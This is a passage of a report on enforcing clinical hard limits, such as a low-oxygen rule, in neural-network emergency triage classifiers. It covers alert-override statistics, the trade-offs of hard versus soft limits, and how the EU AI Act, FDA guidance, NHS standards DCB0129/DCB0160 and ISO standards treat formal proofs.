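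The AI Clinician's developers also planned to test it in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the study's registry entry. They had first shown off-duty clinicians its recommendations for batches of patient data. Another copy, also titled *AI Clinician XP2*, gives June 2023 as the completion date and lists the study's status as unknown.

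### How often staff override alerts

Soft limits depend on staff taking them seriously, and staff often don't. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) examined 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020. Nurses overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of the warnings about a large change in the infusion rate, which were the most common kind. All the researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

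Prescribing software has similar problems. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction warnings (92.2%).

High override rates are not inevitable. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* found that emergency doctors in another Saudi system overrode only 21.9% of medication alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied alerts that appeared only for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode 37% of these alerts overall, and emergency staff overrode 3 of 75.

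An override can also be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a measure of fatigue or unsafe care, because the alert may be a duplicate or the patient may be a known exception. The log should therefore record why staff overrode an alert and what happened to the patient.

### Hard limits and the ways around them

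Hard limits stop indefensible errors. Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, counted 5,589 blocks by hard limits during 2023 in five intensive-care units in Bogotá. Staff tried to program noradrenaline, a vasopressor, at up to 280 micrograms per kilogram per minute, above the pump's hard limit of 0.8.

In the same year, the monitoring system's first, staff ran 34% of infusions in the pump's basic mode, which does not identify the drug and so applies no limit to it. The figure was only about 4% at the institutions in Souza and colleagues' study. But a nurse who meets a hard limit on these pumps can always get around it by leaving the drug library, so the limit depends on staff following the rule against doing that.

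Souza and colleagues attribute 68% of the pumps' "good catches" to hard limits, although hard limits triggered in only 2.5% of infusions. They count every hard-limit alert as a good catch, so the figure can include alerts after which the nurse went on to use basic mode. The data also don't show whether the original dose would have harmed anyone.

In triage, a blank field could be the equivalent of basic mode. If an oxygen saturation of 85% summons a team and a missing reading does not, a busy nurse has an incentive to leave the reading out or repeat the measurement until it shows 86%. This is another reason to make a missing reading trigger its own action.

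Even when blocking works, it can delay treatment that patients need. Penn Medicine describes a trial of an alert, nearly impossible to override, against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm.

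Some hard stops still leave the final decision to a person. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) includes alerts that a third party can override in its definition of hard stops. A triage system could apply the same idea by always classing low oxygen as an emergency and letting a nurse lower the class only after a second clinician has seen the patient. The classifier would have to obey the limit, but staff could still correct a false reading.

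### Why too many hard limits weaken them all

Each new limit looks harmless by itself. Suppose each one wrongly makes an emergency of 1% of the patients who could safely wait, and that the limits do so independently. In a department with 50,000 visits a year, of which 3,000 are by critically ill patients, one limit creates 470 false emergencies. Twenty limits create about 8,600, because

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

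Even if the classifier also puts all 3,000 critically ill patients in the emergency class, they make up only 26% of it, compared with 86% under a single limit. The patient with a saturation of 84% is labelled correctly but is now in a much longer queue.

Staff also learn from false alarms to ignore later ones. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts and classed the alerts' effects as mainly negative in 30 of them. Some staff ignored alarms that could have indicated a deteriorating patient, and some disabled the alarms. TechTarget reports that one study in Powers and colleagues' review found that staff accepted hard stops because they were rare.

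Infusion pumps in a neonatal unit blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum over more than 370,000 infusion starts, or about one in 2,300, according to *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*. The blocked doses were up to 29 times the maximum. Staff overrode 79% of the soft-maximum alerts in the same period.

A hospital can estimate the burden of a limit before switching it on. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* used errors that staff had reported, such as a tenfold infusion rate, to try proposed pump limits on 226 test cases. For triage, the hospital could run each proposed limit on last year's visits and count how many extra patients it would have sent to the front of the queue.

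### Which rules mention a proof

The most important rules and standards for a triage classifier in Europe, the United States or England are the EU's AI Act and Medical Device Regulation, FDA guidance, the NHS clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160, and the international standards ISO 14971 and ISO/IEC 24029-2. None of them requires a supplier to prove that a network obeys a clinical limit throughout a region of inputs.

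| Document | Position on proof over a region |
|---|---|
| AI Act | Not mentioned; a supplier could include one in the technical documentation |
| Medical Device Regulation | Not mentioned; could support the evidence that the software meets its specification |
| FDA guidance | Not mentioned; could support an application |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Not mentioned; could support the safety case |
| ISO 14971 | Not mentioned; could show that a risk control works |
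| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Describes how to produce one, but does not oblige a product to have one |

In medical device regulation, "verification" means checking that a product meets its specification, which suppliers usually do by testing. A supplier can therefore truthfully call a classifier "verified" without having run a neural network verifier.

### The European Union

Annex III of the AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. The supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, state the accuracy in the instructions and build in automatic logging. The hospital must monitor the system, assign trained people to oversee it and keep any logs the hospital controls for at least six months.

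The Act requires suppliers to test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". That wording suits an error rate better than a rule without exceptions. A supplier could set the permitted number of failures at zero, but a test with no failures would still leave the uncertainty that the rule of three describes. A proof could remove that uncertainty, but the Act does not require one.

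The Act also requires that the people overseeing the system can disregard, override or reverse its output. A hard limit that clinicians could not override would be difficult to reconcile with this requirement, but a limit that applies only to the classifier avoids the conflict.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

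A triage classifier can fall into both groups. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device in the EU, and most such software needs an assessment by an independent body. The Medical Device Regulation already applies. Suppliers can combine much of the paperwork for the two laws, but a hospital should ask which date its supplier is working towards.

### The United States

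US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. In its guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, the FDA says this condition is harder to meet for urgent decisions, because a clinician may not have time for the review. A neural network that ranks emergency patients will therefore probably count as a device.

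The FDA published its main guidance on AI-enabled devices as a draft in January 2025, and Taylor's report on the agency's plans lists AI guidance among the priorities for fiscal year 2027. The draft recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant groups of patients. These figures are averages, so they can be high even when a classifier breaks a hard limit, such as the oxygen limit, for some patients.

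Separate final FDA guidance covers planned updates. A manufacturer can describe in advance how it will change a model and which tests each new version must pass, and the FDA can approve this plan along with the device. Those tests could include a new proof that the version obeys every clinical limit.

Much hospital software is outside the FDA's authority. Joyce and colleagues describe US oversight as fragmented among several federal agencies, with states adding their own laws.

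### England

DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Both are mandatory for the NHS in England. Each requires a hazard log, a safety case and a named clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Most entries in the oxygen table have an obvious place in the hazard log or the safety case.

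A proof could support the claim that the network never gives a low priority to a patient with very low oxygen. The safety case would still need other evidence that the data feed works and that staff respond. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS team gathered such evidence by running chest X-ray software in shadow mode, with its results hidden from clinicians, and used the findings to prepare a DCB0160 safety case.

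### The international standards

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify each hazard, trace how it could lead to harm, estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm, and then reduce the risk. The standard gives priority to safe design, then protective measures, then warnings. For low oxygen, a network that obeys the limit is the safer design, the override is a protective measure, and a note telling nurses to watch for low readings is a warning. Manufacturers must also check that each measure works, which a proof could do for the network.

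ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is the only one of the six documents about formal proofs for neural networks. It describes how to choose formal methods and use them to assess robustness properties, such as whether a network's output stays the same over a chosen set of inputs. It is not specific to medicine and contains no clinical limits. A robust network can give the same wrong answer for every input in the set, so a hospital using the standard still has to specify the correct class.

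Since no regulator requires a proof, a hospital that wants one has to require it in the purchase contract. The contract should cover the network file, the constants that rescale its inputs, the property to be proved in clinical units, the verifier's full output and a new verification run before every update. If a supplier refuses to share the network because it is a trade secret, as some will, an independent laboratory could run the verifier under a confidentiality agreement and give the hospital the result with a hash of the file it checked.
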